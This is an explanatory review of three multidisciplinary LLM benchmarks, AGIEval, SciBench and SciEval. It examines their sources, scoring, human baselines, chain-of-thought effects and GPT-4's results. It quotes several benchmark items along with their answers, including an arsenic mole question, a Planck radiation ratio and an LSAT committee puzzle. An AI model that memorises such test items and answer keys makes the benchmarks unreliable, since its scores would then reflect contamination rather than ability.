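# Multidisciplinary question-answering benchmarks for large language models: SciEval, SciBench, AGIEval and what they measure

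## What are these benchmarks and why were they built?

AGIEval, SciBench and SciEval are collections of exam, textbook and science questions for testing large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Three separate research teams released them between April and August 2023. Each collection covers many subjects, and each team argued that its questions go beyond recall of facts to test harder reasoning.

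A language model takes in text and produces more text, an ability it learns from a very large body of writing called its training data. Inspecting the program doesn't show how much chemistry or law the model has learned, so researchers ask it questions and count the correct answers. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, describes such tests as common and possibly of particular use to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but unable to meet every aim of evaluation.

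### From a question to a score

An *item* in a benchmark is a question together with its reference answer. Sun, Han and colleagues (2023) print an example in *SciEval* that shows the whole procedure. In the prompt, the text sent to the model, the researchers ask it to choose one of four options and reply with only a letter. They then ask how many atoms there are in 3.5 moles of arsenic and list four numbers. The model answers "D", for 2.1 × 10²⁴. This matches the *answer key*, the list of reference answers, so the model gets the point.

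*Accuracy* is the percentage of items that a model answers correctly. AGIEval has 200 physics questions from the gaokao, China's college entrance exam, and *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39.0% on them in the plainest setting, or 78 right answers. That score covers only those 200 questions, but most readers want to know how the model would do on similar physics questions in general. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice, uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the fixed set and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is always less certain, because another draw of 200 questions could have been easier or harder.

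The arsenic item is a *multiple-choice question*, meaning that the model picks its answer from listed options. Random guessing gets some of these right, so a score means little until it is compared with the *chance level*, the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options. GPT-4 scored 25.84% on a set of four-option physics questions in SciEval, about the same as guessing.

In a *free-response question* the model must produce the answer without options. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SCIBENCH*, take an example from a physical chemistry textbook. It asks for the ratio between the energy that an ideal radiator at 298 kelvin gives off at a wavelength of 450 nanometres (blue light) and at 700 nanometres (red light). The solution needs Planck's radiation law, which gives the ratio as

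(λ₂/λ₁)⁵ × (e^(hc/λ₂kT) − 1) / (e^(hc/λ₁kT) − 1),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two wavelengths, T is the temperature, and h, c and k are physical constants. The first factor is about 9.1 and the rest about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the answer is roughly 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Nobody guesses that. The price is harder marking, since a correct answer can arrive as a fraction, a rounded decimal or a number in another unit. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by keeping to textbook problems whose answer is a single number.

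Producing the formula from what the model learned in training is *recall*. Applying it to the two wavelengths and completing the calculation takes more than recall. GPT-4 wrote down the right law but got the arithmetic wrong. It would have received the same mark if it had forgotten the law, so accuracy alone does not measure how much of a test is recall and how much is reasoning.

The step-by-step working that GPT-4 wrote before it answered is called a *chain of thought*. In 2023, researchers usually had to ask for it. Zhong and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the question, then gave the model its own explanation back and asked for the answer. *Reasoning models*, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, are trained to write long working before they answer, and many have a setting for how much effort to use. None of the three teams tested a reasoning model.

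Prompts also differ in whether they include worked examples. A *zero-shot* prompt has none, while a *few-shot* prompt has a few. Zhong and colleagues typically gave five, and Sun and colleagues three. The same model can therefore have several scores on the same questions. GPT-4's zero-shot score on AGIEval's SAT mathematics questions rose from 64.6% to 95.0% when it wrote a chain of thought before answering. Comparing two published scores can mislead if the prompts differ.

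A *multimodal* question or model uses images as well as text, as with a SciBench problem that includes a graph. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If that data included a web page with the arsenic question and its solution, a model that answers "D" may be reproducing the solution from that page. *Saturation* occurs when the best models score so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the top five models in the paper's data scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of five questions.

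These benchmarks all test how a model answers fixed questions. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, separately treats the evaluation of AI agents, which includes tool use and long tasks.

### What came before, and what the three teams wanted to add

Older tests of language models, such as GLUE and SuperGLUE, checked skills like recognising a paraphrase or the sentiment of a sentence. Later benchmarks used questions more like those students get in school. MMLU (2020) has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions across the humanities, social sciences and sciences. GSM8K (2021) has 8,500 grade-school maths word problems, and MATH, from the same year, has 12,500 competition problems. ScienceQA (2022) is a multimodal set of about 21,000 questions from elementary and high-school science lessons.

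Zhong and colleagues at Microsoft objected to tests that researchers had assembled to probe particular machine skills. They thought MMLU was a step in the right direction, but complained that it was only in English and that its makers had not made clear where the questions came from. They therefore built AGIEval from official exams for people. It includes the gaokao, which about 12 million students take each year, and the SAT, which 1.7 million take, as well as entrance tests for law and business schools, the Chinese lawyer qualification and civil service exams, and mathematics competitions. Because human results are available for these exams, the team could compare models with the average test taker and the top 1%. They left out every question that needs a human marker, such as an essay. Much of AGIEval comes from earlier datasets, including 1,000 problems from MATH.

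Zhong and colleagues cite the standing of the exams used in AGIEval as a reason to trust the benchmark. This is a good reason to trust the questions, but an exam that sorts people well does not necessarily measure the same abilities in a model, which may solve the questions in ways the examiners did not have in mind.

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, Caltech and the University of Washington suspected that high exam scores overstated what language models could do. GPT-4 had scored 163 out of 170 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American test for graduate admission. But many benchmarks covered only school-level problems, and the broader ones, in which they included MMLU and AGIEval, required only basic computations such as addition, multiplication and powers. Most also had no pictures. SciBench therefore takes its problems from ten university textbooks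 in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and solving them may require calculus, differential equations or probability theory. The team took problems from PDF files and looked for ones that were not readily available online as text, to lower the risk that models had seen them in training.

Their complaint about basic computations is only partly convincing. A test without calculus cannot show whether a model can do calculus, but advanced operations and hard reasoning are different things. A competition problem may need only arithmetic and still be difficult (the average human score that Zhong and colleagues list for the MATH problems is 40%), while many textbook integrals are routine for anyone who knows the method.

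Sun and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built SciEval with scientific research in mind. They found that general benchmarks drew their science questions from teaching materials, that specialised ones covered a single discipline, and that neither kind had a scheme for distinguishing scientific abilities. They based theirs on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that runs from remembering to creating, and condensed its six levels into four abilities: basic knowledge, knowledge application, scientific calculation and research ability. Because they worried about leaked questions, they made part of SciEval "dynamic", with a program that generates questions from physics formulas or a database of molecules and can produce new ones for each update. Another small part has open-ended questions about twelve laboratory experiments, and people mark the answers.

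All three papers appeared online in 2023 and in conference proceedings the year after; Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2024) published theirs in June.

| | AGIEval | SciBench | SciEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Microsoft | UCLA, Caltech, University of Washington | Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| First release; venue | April 2023; Findings of NAACL 2024 | July 2023; ICML 2024 | August 2023; AAAI 2024 |
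| Size | 8,062 items in 20 tasks | 869 textbook problems, plus 103 from course exams | About 18,000 items |
| Subjects | School subjects, mathematics, law, logic, reading | Physics, chemistry, mathematics; computer science in the exams | Biology, chemistry, physics |
| Level | College entrance to professional qualification | University | Mixed, up to university laboratory courses and medical board exams |
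| Language | Chinese and English | English | English |
| Source of questions | Official exams, partly through earlier datasets | Ten textbooks; seven sets of course exams | A question-and-answer website, a molecule database, earlier datasets, formulas, laboratory courses |
| Answer format | Mostly multiple-choice, some free-response | Free-response, a single number for the textbook problems | Mostly multiple-choice; some yes/no/maybe, free-response and open-ended |
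| Images | No | 177 of the 869 textbook problems | No |
| Scores split by | Exam and subject, beside human results | Textbook; errors also by missing skill | Subject, ability, and fixed, dynamic or experimental part |

SciEval's size is approximate because Sun and colleagues give several figures. They report about 18,000 questions in their text and 15,901 in their comparison with other benchmarks, while their subject totals add up to 16,522 for the fixed questions alone.

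### How each team compared its test with the others

Papers that introduce a benchmark often include a table comparing it with others on features the authors consider important. In the SciBench paper, Wang and colleagues compare twelve benchmarks on ten features: mathematics, chemistry, physics, algebra, calculus, statistics, college-level questions, pictures, worked solutions and free response. Only SciBench is marked as having all ten. The table omits biology, a second language and newly generated questions, all of which SciBench lacks.

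The table in the SciEval paper uses different columns, and SciEval comes out ahead. Sun and colleagues compare seven benchmarks by field, ability, source, question type, size and whether the questions are dynamic. Only SciEval covers all four abilities, which Sun and colleagues defined themselves, and only SciEval has dynamic or open-ended questions. The table omits SciBench, although the paper describes it elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues compare AGIEval with MMLU in prose, on official sources and number of languages, and AGIEval does better on both.

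Several entries for SciEval in the SciBench paper's comparison table are doubtful. Wang and colleagues tick mathematics, which is not one of SciEval's subjects; its thousands of calculation questions are in biology, chemistry and physics. They leave free response blank, although SciEval's experiments require open-ended answers and 2,000 generated chemistry questions require answers such as a molecular weight, with no options given. Their paper's review of earlier work also mentions SciEval's "subjective questions". They leave college level blank too, which is hard to reconcile with SciEval's experiments from university courses. Most of SciEval is multiple-choice, though, and a tick or a blank cannot show that a feature applies to only some questions.

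In that table, Wang and colleagues also leave free response blank for AGIEval. They tick it for MATH, even though AGIEval contains 1,000 MATH problems and another 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the gaokao, together about 14% of the test.

*SciKnowEval* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) later reversed several of these judgments. It lists SciEval as a college-level benchmark that covers physics, biology and chemistry and includes questions where the model must generate an answer. It does not count AGIEval as college level, although Wang and colleagues did. It also wrongly gives the number of AGIEval's science questions as 8,062, which is the size of the whole test, including law and reading, and it lists 789 problems for SciBench, whose makers count 869 from textbooks alone.

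## What does AGIEval measure with exams written for people?

AGIEval has 8,062 items across 20 tasks. Its comparison of models with human test takers is limited by the quality of the questions that Zhong and colleagues kept and the human performance figures they found.

### Where the questions came from

Nine of the tasks, with 2,080 items, come from the gaokao. They cover geography, biology, history, chemistry, physics, English, Chinese and mathematics, which has one multiple-choice task and one fill-in-the-blank task. Two more tasks, with 426 items, contain SAT questions in English and mathematics. Zhong and colleagues collected these 2,506 items from public websites. The remaining 5,556 items, 69% of the benchmark, come from existing datasets.

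One thousand of the reused items are from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and date from 1991 to 2016. Two earlier papers, *From LSAT* (2021) and *AR-LSAT* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2021), had put them into a usable form. The items comprise 510 logical reasoning questions about short arguments, 260 reading questions and 230 analytical reasoning questions. The analytical questions are puzzles that need no outside knowledge. In an example from *AR-LSAT*, seven directors, A to G, each sit on committee X or committee Y. F and G sit on different committees, and so do A and E. If C is on X, then D and E are on Y. The test taker must decide which of five arrangements is possible when D and F are on X. C must be on Y, because C on X would force D onto Y. G must also be on Y, because F is on X. These two deductions eliminate three options, and the rule about A and E eliminates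 a fourth. The correct answer is the remaining option, that C and E are both on Y.

The civil service questions also test logic. For *LogiQA*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) took them from China's national exam, removed those with images or tables, and had five translators put the rest into English. AGIEval includes 651 of them in both Chinese and English, so its total of 8,062 questions counts these twice.

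AGIEval includes 2,000 questions for the Chinese lawyer qualification from *JEC-QA*, a 2019 dataset by Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (a different Zhong from AGIEval's). Half concern legal concepts and half ask how the law applies to a case, such as which crime someone committed by paying a debt with counterfeit money. About half the questions in the full dataset have more than one correct option, but AGIEval's later version 1.1 allows only one answer per question.

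The last two tasks are mathematical. One has 254 GRE and GMAT (business school admission test) questions, which are algebra word problems from AQuA-RAT, a dataset by Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (*Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, 2017). The other has 1,000 competition problems from MATH, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues drew from American school contests such as the AMC and the harder AIME (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021).

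Zhong and colleagues are too generous in describing all of this as official exam material. The JEC-QA team started with 2,700 questions from real exams and 30,371 practice exercises from websites. For AQuA-RAT, Ling and colleagues collected 34,202 problems of the kind found in the GRE and GMAT, then paid online workers to write another 70,318 like them. *MathQA* (2019), which reused the dataset, found many near-duplicates with only the story or the numbers changed. JEC-QA and AQuA-RAT together make up 28% of AGIEval, and many of those items may never have appeared in an official exam.

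AGIEval also leaves out much of what the exams contain. Zhong and colleagues dropped essays and other subjective questions, which let them score every answer automatically and consistently. They also kept the benchmark to text because the models they could test at the time did not accept images. These were reasonable decisions for a benchmark that other teams could run cheaply. But a high score in gaokao history, for example, reflects only the multiple-choice part of an exam in which students also write explanations.

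### What GPT-4 scored in 2023

Zhong and colleagues tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older Text-Davinci-003) and Vicuna-13B, a small open model. The table gives GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy when it answered directly and when it wrote a chain of thought first. The last two columns give the human figures from the paper.

| Task | Items | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, chain of thought | "Average" human | "Top" human |
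|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE/GMAT algebra (AQuA-RAT) | 254 | 40.6 | 73.2 | 85 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 1,000 | 35.7 | 47.7 | 40 | 90 |
| Civil service logic, English | 651 | 49.3 | 57.8 | 86 | 95 |
| Civil service logic, Chinese | 651 | 58.8 | 57.5 | 88 | 96 |
| Lawyer exam, concepts | 1,000 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 71 | 78 |
| Lawyer exam, cases | 1,000 | 31.1 | 29.8 | 58 | 85 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 230 | 35.2 | 34.4 | 56 | 91 |
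| LSAT logical reasoning | 510 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 56 | 91 |
| LSAT reading | 260 | 85.9 | 85.1 | 56 | 91 |
| SAT Math | 220 | 64.6 | 95.0 | 66 | 94 |
| SAT English | 206 | 88.8 | 85.9 | 66 | 94 |
| *SAT English without passages* | *206* | *51.0* | *25.2* | *66* | *94* |
| Gaokao Chinese | 246 | 53.3 | 44.7 | 65 | 85 |
| Gaokao English | 306 | 91.9 | 92.5 | 69 | 91 |
| Gaokao geography | 199 | 76.9 | 72.4 | 65 | 85 |
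| Gaokao history | 243 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 64 | 85 |
| Gaokao biology | 210 | 75.7 | 71.9 | 68 | 89 |
| Gaokao chemistry | 207 | 51.7 | 52.2 | 66 | 86 |
| Gaokao physics | 200 | 39.0 | 45.5 | 71 | 94 |
| Gaokao mathematics, multiple-choice | 351 | 47.0 | 50.7 | 73 | 96 |
| Gaokao mathematics, fill-in | 118 | 16.1 | 15.3 | 73 | 96 |
| **Average in the paper** | | **56.4** | **58.4** | **67** | **91** |

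With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 averaged 58.4%, ChatGPT 43.2% and Text-Davinci-003 37.4%. GPT-4 beat the listed human average in nine of the 20 tasks and the top human score in two, SAT Math and gaokao English. Its LSAT results were especially uneven. It answered more than 80% of the logical reasoning and reading questions correctly, but only 34.4% of the analytical puzzles, where guessing among five options gives 20%. Later models score much higher.

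The published average of 58.4% covers the 20 tasks and a control experiment, shown in italics, in which Zhong and colleagues removed the reading passages. Without the control's score of 25.2, the chain-of-thought total falls from 1,225.8 to 1,200.6, and the average over the 20 tasks is 60.0. The human average hardly changes, because the paper repeats the ordinary SAT figure of 66 in the control row.

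Even GPT-4's 60.0% average depends on giving every task the same weight, so 118 fill-in questions count as much as 1,000 legal cases. Weighting every item equally would lower it to about 54.5%. AGIEval averages from different papers may not be comparable if they were calculated differently.

### Reading questions without the reading

In the control experiment, GPT-4 received the SAT English questions and their options but not the passages they refer to. It still answered 105 of 206 questions correctly (51.0%) in the zero-shot setting. Guessing among four options would give about 52 correct answers. With the passages, GPT-4 answered 183 correctly.

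GPT-4 could do this in at least three ways. The options may give the answer away, for instance when one is cautiously worded and the others make sweeping claims. General knowledge may be enough when a passage is about a familiar scientific finding or a famous speech. Or GPT-4 may have seen the questions in training, since they came from public websites. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Zhong and colleagues did compare questions from before and after GPT-4's training data ended, but only for six gaokao subjects.

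Research on people shows that beating chance does not require memory. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, found that college students did well above chance without the passages, and that those with higher verbal SAT scores tended to do better. Powers and Wilson (1993) studied a revised version of the test in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*. According to Education Week (1994), they gave questions without passages to 350 high school juniors before the new SAT was in use. These students also beat chance, though they did worse than 10,000 others who had the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions.

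The psychologists disagreed about what this meant. In *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, Katz and Lautenschlager concluded that scores depended substantially on factors that had little to do with understanding the passage. In *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, Freedle and Kostin (1996) reanalysed studies critical of the test and examined how one question about a passage can help people guess the answer to another. Such clues probably do not explain GPT-4's result, because AGIEval stores each question as a separate item.

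GPT-4 lost 38 points on average without the passages, more than the largest difference on any one question in the student study. So it did use the passages, although it also started from a higher score and had more points to lose. The comparison between models is more worrying for the benchmark. GPT-4 beat Text-Davinci-003 by 14.0 points in the zero-shot setting with passages (88.8% against 74.8%) and by 12.6 points without them (51.0% against 38.4%), so it kept most of its lead on a reading test even without the passages. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, since a model at 88.8% has little room to extend its lead.

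Oddly, chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-4's score without passages from 51.0% to 25.2%, while the two older models improved slightly. I would normally take such a drop as a sign of lost ability, but worked examples brought GPT-4 back to 62.6% even with a chain of thought. When GPT-4 had to explain its reasoning first, it may have pointed out that the passage was missing instead of choosing an option. If so, the marking counted a sensible response as wrong.

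### When a chain of thought helped

Across the 20 real tasks, writing a chain of thought raised GPT-4's zero-shot average by 3.4 points. The gain came from three English mathematics tasks. GPT-4 improved by 32.6 points on the GRE and GMAT problems, 30.4 on SAT Math and 12.0 on MATH. The other 17 tasks together showed a small net loss. Its score fell in 11 tasks, with the largest drop, 8.6 points, in gaokao Chinese.

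The gains in algebra make sense because a model that writes down intermediate results doesn't have to produce the answer all at once. But this only works if the intermediate steps are good. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues found that models did worse on MATH when they wrote out a solution before answering. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the losses in 2023 arose because the models sometimes wrote a faulty explanation, which led them to a wrong answer.

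The AGIEval paper also argues that the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting depends on language. Its best evidence is the civil service exam, which has the same questions in English and Chinese. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4's score from 49.3% to 57.8% in English but lowered it from 58.8% to 57.5% in Chinese, and ChatGPT showed the same pattern. However, when the prompt included worked examples, chain-of-thought prompting slightly lowered GPT-4's score in both languages. The paper also reports that it hurt performance on Chinese mathematics. It did for ChatGPT, but GPT-4 improved on the multiple-choice gaokao mathematics questions and gained 6.5 points in gaokao physics, which is also in Chinese. The evidence for a general language effect is fairly weak.

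Zhong and colleagues could use GPT-4 only through a chat interface, and they note that it could write out reasoning steps even when the prompt did not ask for them. The "direct" scores may therefore reflect some step-by-step reasoning, which would make the measured effect of chain-of-thought prompting too small.

### Four kinds of mistake

To find out why models failed, Zhong and colleagues asked experts such as PhD students to read ChatGPT's explanations for wrong answers. They report sampling 100 explanations per task, but this cannot be right for every task, since ChatGPT's scores imply only 46 wrong answers in SAT English and 48 in gaokao English.

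The experts gave each answer a 1 or a 0 for four abilities:

- *Understanding*: did the model grasp what the question meant?
- *Knowledge*: did it recall the right facts or formulas?
- *Reasoning*: were its steps, or at least its plan, correct?
- *Calculation*: did it do the mathematics correctly?

The AGIEval evaluation of ChatGPT covered understanding, knowledge, calculation and reasoning, but left out abilities that a task did not need, such as calculation in the LSAT. ChatGPT usually understood the question. It often lacked specialist knowledge in law, biology and physics, and its calculations were worse in chemistry and biology than in mathematics. Reasoning was the weakest of the four abilities, especially in tasks with many steps.

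Some of ChatGPT's errors are clear failures of logic. One puzzle has a rule that if Myers is on a team, Ortega and Paine cannot be. ChatGPT rejected a team because it included Ortega and Paine, although Myers was not on it. In another puzzle, it treated "if Kayne, then Jaramillo" as equivalent to "if Jaramillo, then Kayne". Other errors are harder to classify. In one, ChatGPT was told that Kevin leads a morning session and that Kevin and Rebecca lead sessions on the same day, and it concluded that Rebecca's session must be in the morning. Zhong and colleagues call this a lack of common sense about mornings and days, but it could just as well be a mistake in reasoning.

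A sample of wrong answers can show why the model failed. If ChatGPT usually understood even the questions it got wrong, for example, misreading was not its main problem. But the sample cannot show how often the model reasons well, because it leaves out all the correct answers. The same rate of faulty reasoning among wrong answers can therefore reflect very different levels of ability. If the experts had found faulty reasoning in 80% of the wrong answers in two tasks, that would be about 37 of 206 questions (18%) in SAT English, but 62% of the questions in LSAT analytical reasoning, where ChatGPT got 178 of 230 wrong.

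It also cannot reveal correct answers that rest on bad reasoning. To estimate how common these are, the experts would have had to read a random sample of all the explanations without knowing which answers were right.

### Who were the "average" and "top" humans?

AGIEval's main claim about human performance is that GPT-4 beat the average on the SAT, the LSAT and mathematics competitions. As human baselines for the gaokao, SAT, LSAT, GRE and GMAT, Zhong and colleagues used the scores of the median test taker and the top 1%, scaled so that full marks equal 100. For MATH, LogiQA and JEC-QA, they copied the human scores from the datasets' original papers.

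AGIEval's claim that GPT-4 beats the average human has the least support in mathematics competitions. The human scores come from Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave six university students 20 MATH problems, an hour and no calculator. AGIEval's "average" of 40% is the score of one student who does not like mathematics and solved 8 problems. Its "top" score of 90% belongs to a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who solved 18. The other four solved 13, 14, 15 and 18. All six together averaged 72%, well above GPT-4's 47.7%, so GPT-4 beat only one student on a sample of 20 problems. These scores don't show how a typical contestant or a typical adult would do, and a typical adult might score below 40%.

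The figures for LogiQA come from three postgraduates, who averaged 86% on 500 questions. The "top" figure of 95% is the share of questions that at least one of the three answered correctly, not any one person's score. Liu and colleagues used it to estimate a ceiling for human performance.

In JEC-QA, the "average" humans were people with no legal experience and the "top" humans were legal professionals. Both groups could read passages that a search engine had retrieved from a database of laws and a study guide. GPT-4 had to answer from memory, so part of the large gap between its 31.9% on legal concepts and the untrained people's 71% comes from their access to those passages.

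The LSAT gives candidates one overall scaled score, so Zhong and colleagues used 56% as the human score for all three of its sections. This makes the comparison with models unreliable for any one section, although the error may not be large for analytical reasoning. In the AR-LSAT study, ten undergraduates got 59.7% on about 100 analytical reasoning questions. GPT-4's 34.4% is far below both figures.

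A scaled score also differs from a percentage of correct answers. If 66 for the SAT means a score divided by the maximum of 1,600, it stands for 1,056 points. But SAT scores start at 400, so the lowest possible score on this scale would be 25. Measured from 400, 1,056 points would be 55% of the available range. The human gaokao scores include essays and other questions that AGIEval left out, so people and models did not take the same test.

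GPT-4 outscored the typical student on the SAT by too much for these objections to change the result. Its LSAT result also still holds for the exam as a whole, since it answered about 71% of the 1,000 questions correctly. Where the margin is small, as in gaokao biology (71.9% against 68%), the human figures are too rough to show who did better. Zhong and colleagues call them only a useful approximation.

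### Do models fail on the questions people find hard?

Exam results are informative about people partly because a student who can do the hard questions can nearly always do the easy ones. This may not be true of models. Across AGIEval's 20 tasks, the correlation between the "average" human figure and GPT-4's chain-of-thought score is almost exactly zero, but this is weak evidence because the human data are so mixed.

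Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) examined model performance question by question in *GAOKAO-Eval*. They tested models released before the June 2024 gaokao on that exam's papers, so the questions could not have been in the training data. They kept the essays and other written answers, which 54 experienced teachers marked without knowing that machines had written them.

For the analysis they used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives the probability that a person answers a question correctly as

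P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)),

where θ is the person's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. If the question is one unit easier, the probability rises to 73%, and if it is one unit harder, it falls to 27%. Plotted against difficulty, the scores should follow a smooth downward curve.

The models' scores did not closely follow question difficulty. The best-fitting curve had an R² of about −0.22, which means that it predicted scores worse than using the average score for every question would. Models often did about as well on hard questions as on easy ones, and their results varied widely among questions of similar difficulty. Lei and colleagues conclude that high exam scores do not show humanlike ability, even when the models cannot have seen the questions.

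The size of this mismatch is uncertain because the difficulty ratings came from annotators and language models rather than from the results of students who sat the exam.

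## What does SciBench measure with university textbook problems?

SciBench has 869 textbook problems, each with a number as its answer. The problems list no options, so a model can't eliminate some and guess, as it can on most AGIEval questions. It usually has to find the right formula, rearrange it and do the arithmetic, and a mistake in any of these steps loses all credit for the problem. SciBench also tried to identify which step went wrong.

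### How the team chose the problems

Wang and colleagues wanted problems that involved advanced mathematics and whose text was hard to find online. They also wanted some with worked solutions, so that they could see where a model made its mistake, and some with pictures.

Annotators used a character-recognition program to turn the textbooks' PDF pages into LaTeX, a typesetting format for formulas, and checked that every file compiled. This check catches a broken formula but not a condition missing from the question.

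SciBench converts each answer to a decimal with three places so that a computer can mark it. For example, √2/π becomes 0.450. For very large and very small numbers, it moves the power of ten into the unit, so 2.2 × 10⁻³¹ metres becomes 2.2 in units of 10⁻³¹ metres. The standard prompt says that the problem specifies the unit. If that unit includes the power of ten, it indicates the approximate size of the answer, which makes some problems easier than they were in the textbook.

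Because SciBench requires numerical answers, it also leaves out proofs, derivations and explanations. In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023), the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson compare SciBench with their own test problems. They found few problems in SciBench like those in their "Calculation-Free" group.

The size of SciBench depends on the version. The first preprint, from July 2023, had 695 textbook problems. A later version of the paper has 789, of which 94 include pictures, and the final one has 869, of which 177 do. The growth came from problems with pictures, while the text-only part went from 695 to 692. Later papers therefore give different sizes. *MMSciBench* (2025) lists 869 problems, *HiSciBench* (2025) lists 692, and *SciKnowEval* lists 789, which matches the middle version. Some papers use only a selection. *Adapting While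 Learning* (2024) uses 266 problems for training and 120 for testing, and *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) uses 107. Wang and colleagues also made minor changes to the data after its release, so two SciBench scores may not be comparable.

The published text-only scores are based on even fewer problems. For example, GPT-4's 45.79% on Atkins's *Physical Chemistry* corresponds to 49 right answers out of 107, although the middle version has 126 problems from that book. The 19 left out are the 3 with pictures and the 16 with worked solutions. The same subtraction works for all ten textbooks and leaves 583 scored problems. The table shows these counts and the zero-shot accuracy of GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4-Turbo.

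| Textbook | Problems (of 789) | Scored | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fundamentals of Physics* | 153 | 73 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| *Statistical Thermodynamics* | 84 | 67 | 17.9 | 26.9 |
| *Classical Dynamics of Particles and Systems* | 58 | 47 | 25.5 | 21.3 |
| *Quantum Chemistry* (Levine) | 42 | 34 | 26.5 | 35.3 |
| *Quantum Chemistry* (McQuarrie) | 48 | 39 | 28.2 | 41.0 |
| *Physical Chemistry* | 126 | 107 | 45.8 | 57.0 |
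| *Physical Chemistry, Quanta, Matter, and Change* | 61 | 49 | 22.4 | 26.5 |
| *Calculus: Early Transcendentals* | 61 | 42 | 54.8 | 52.4 |
| *Probability and Statistical Inference* | 100 | 75 | 49.3 | 61.3 |
| *Elementary Differential Equations* | 56 | 50 | 32.0 | 46.0 |
| **All** | **789** | **583** | **33.8** | **41.0** |

GPT-4 did best on the calculus textbook and worst on thermodynamics. It solved about 46% of the mathematics problems, 35% of the chemistry problems and 22% of the physics problems. These results are evidence against the idea that SciBench is hard because of its advanced mathematics.

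Wang and colleagues print one example problem from each textbook. Of the eight from physics, chemistry and calculus, only one needs an integral, to find the probability that a particle is in a certain region. The calculus example describes a conical pile of ore whose radius is always 1.5 times its height. The pile is 60 feet high and grows by 60,000π cubic feet an hour, and the student must work out when it will be 100 feet high. The cone's volume is 0.75π times the height cubed, so the pile has to grow by 588,000π cubic feet, which takes 9.8 hours. A good school pupil could do this without calculus. Eight examples may not represent the whole benchmark, but they suggest that many of its problems are hard because the solver must choose the right relation and carry numbers through several steps without error.

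### The Planck problem in three steps

These steps can fail separately, for example in the problem of calculating the ratio of an ideal radiator's output at 450 nanometres to its output at 700 nanometres when its temperature is 298 kelvin.

1. *Recall the law.* Planck's law gives the output at wavelength λ as (2hc²/λ⁵) × 1/(e^(hc/λkT) − 1).
2. *Form the ratio.* When the solver divides the output at 450 nanometres by the output at 700, the constant 2hc² cancels. This leaves (700/450)⁵ × (e^68.97 − 1)/(e^107.29 − 1).
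3. *Compute.* The two "− 1" terms are negligible beside such large exponentials, so the expression reduces to 9.11 × e^−38.32, or 2.08 × 10⁻¹⁶. The textbook has 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶, a difference small enough to come from rounding.

The third step is sensitive to small errors because the temperature and wavelengths appear in an exponent. If the solver gets 39.32 instead of 38.32, the answer shrinks by a factor of 2.7.

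Wang and colleagues show two attempts by GPT-4. In the chain-of-thought attempt, it gave the law correctly but calculated the output at 450 nanometres as 1.23 × 10⁻¹⁶, almost 15 orders of magnitude higher than the correct value of about 1.67 × 10⁻³¹. It then gave the ratio as 4.39, which is physically implausible because it would mean that an object at room temperature gives off more blue light than red.

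In the second attempt, GPT-4 had to write a Python program for the calculation. Its program contained the formula

(λ₂/λ₁)⁵ × (e^(hc/λ₁kT) − 1) / (e^(hc/λ₂kT) − 1).

The first factor is right, but the two wavelengths are swapped in the exponentials. Python evaluates this formula accurately, but the result, about 4 × 10¹⁷, is useless. Python handled the third step, but this time GPT-4 failed at the second, which it had to do itself.

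The paper prints different final answers, 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the chain of thought and 3.95 × 10³³ for Python. Both make sense if the team moved 10⁻¹⁶ into the unit. GPT-4's 4.39 then becomes 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is only about twice the correct value, even though its working was off by far more. The Python result of 3.95 × 10¹⁷ becomes 3.95 × 10³³ in units of 10⁻¹⁶.

### What prompts and tools changed in 2023 and 2024

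GPT-4 had the best average in the final paper, solving 43.22% of the problems (252 of 583) with worked examples in the prompt and Python for the calculations. On the problems with pictures, the best model scored 13.8%. Newer models have scored much higher. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) reports SciBench scores of 72.1% for o3 and 72.0% for GPT-5, both at high effort.

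Chain-of-thought prompting appeared to lower GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy, from 33.79% to 28.52%. That is about 31 fewer correct answers, 19 of them in *Physical Chemistry*. Claude 2, Mistral-7B and two LLaMA-2 models also scored slightly lower, while GPT-3.5 gained 2.6 points.

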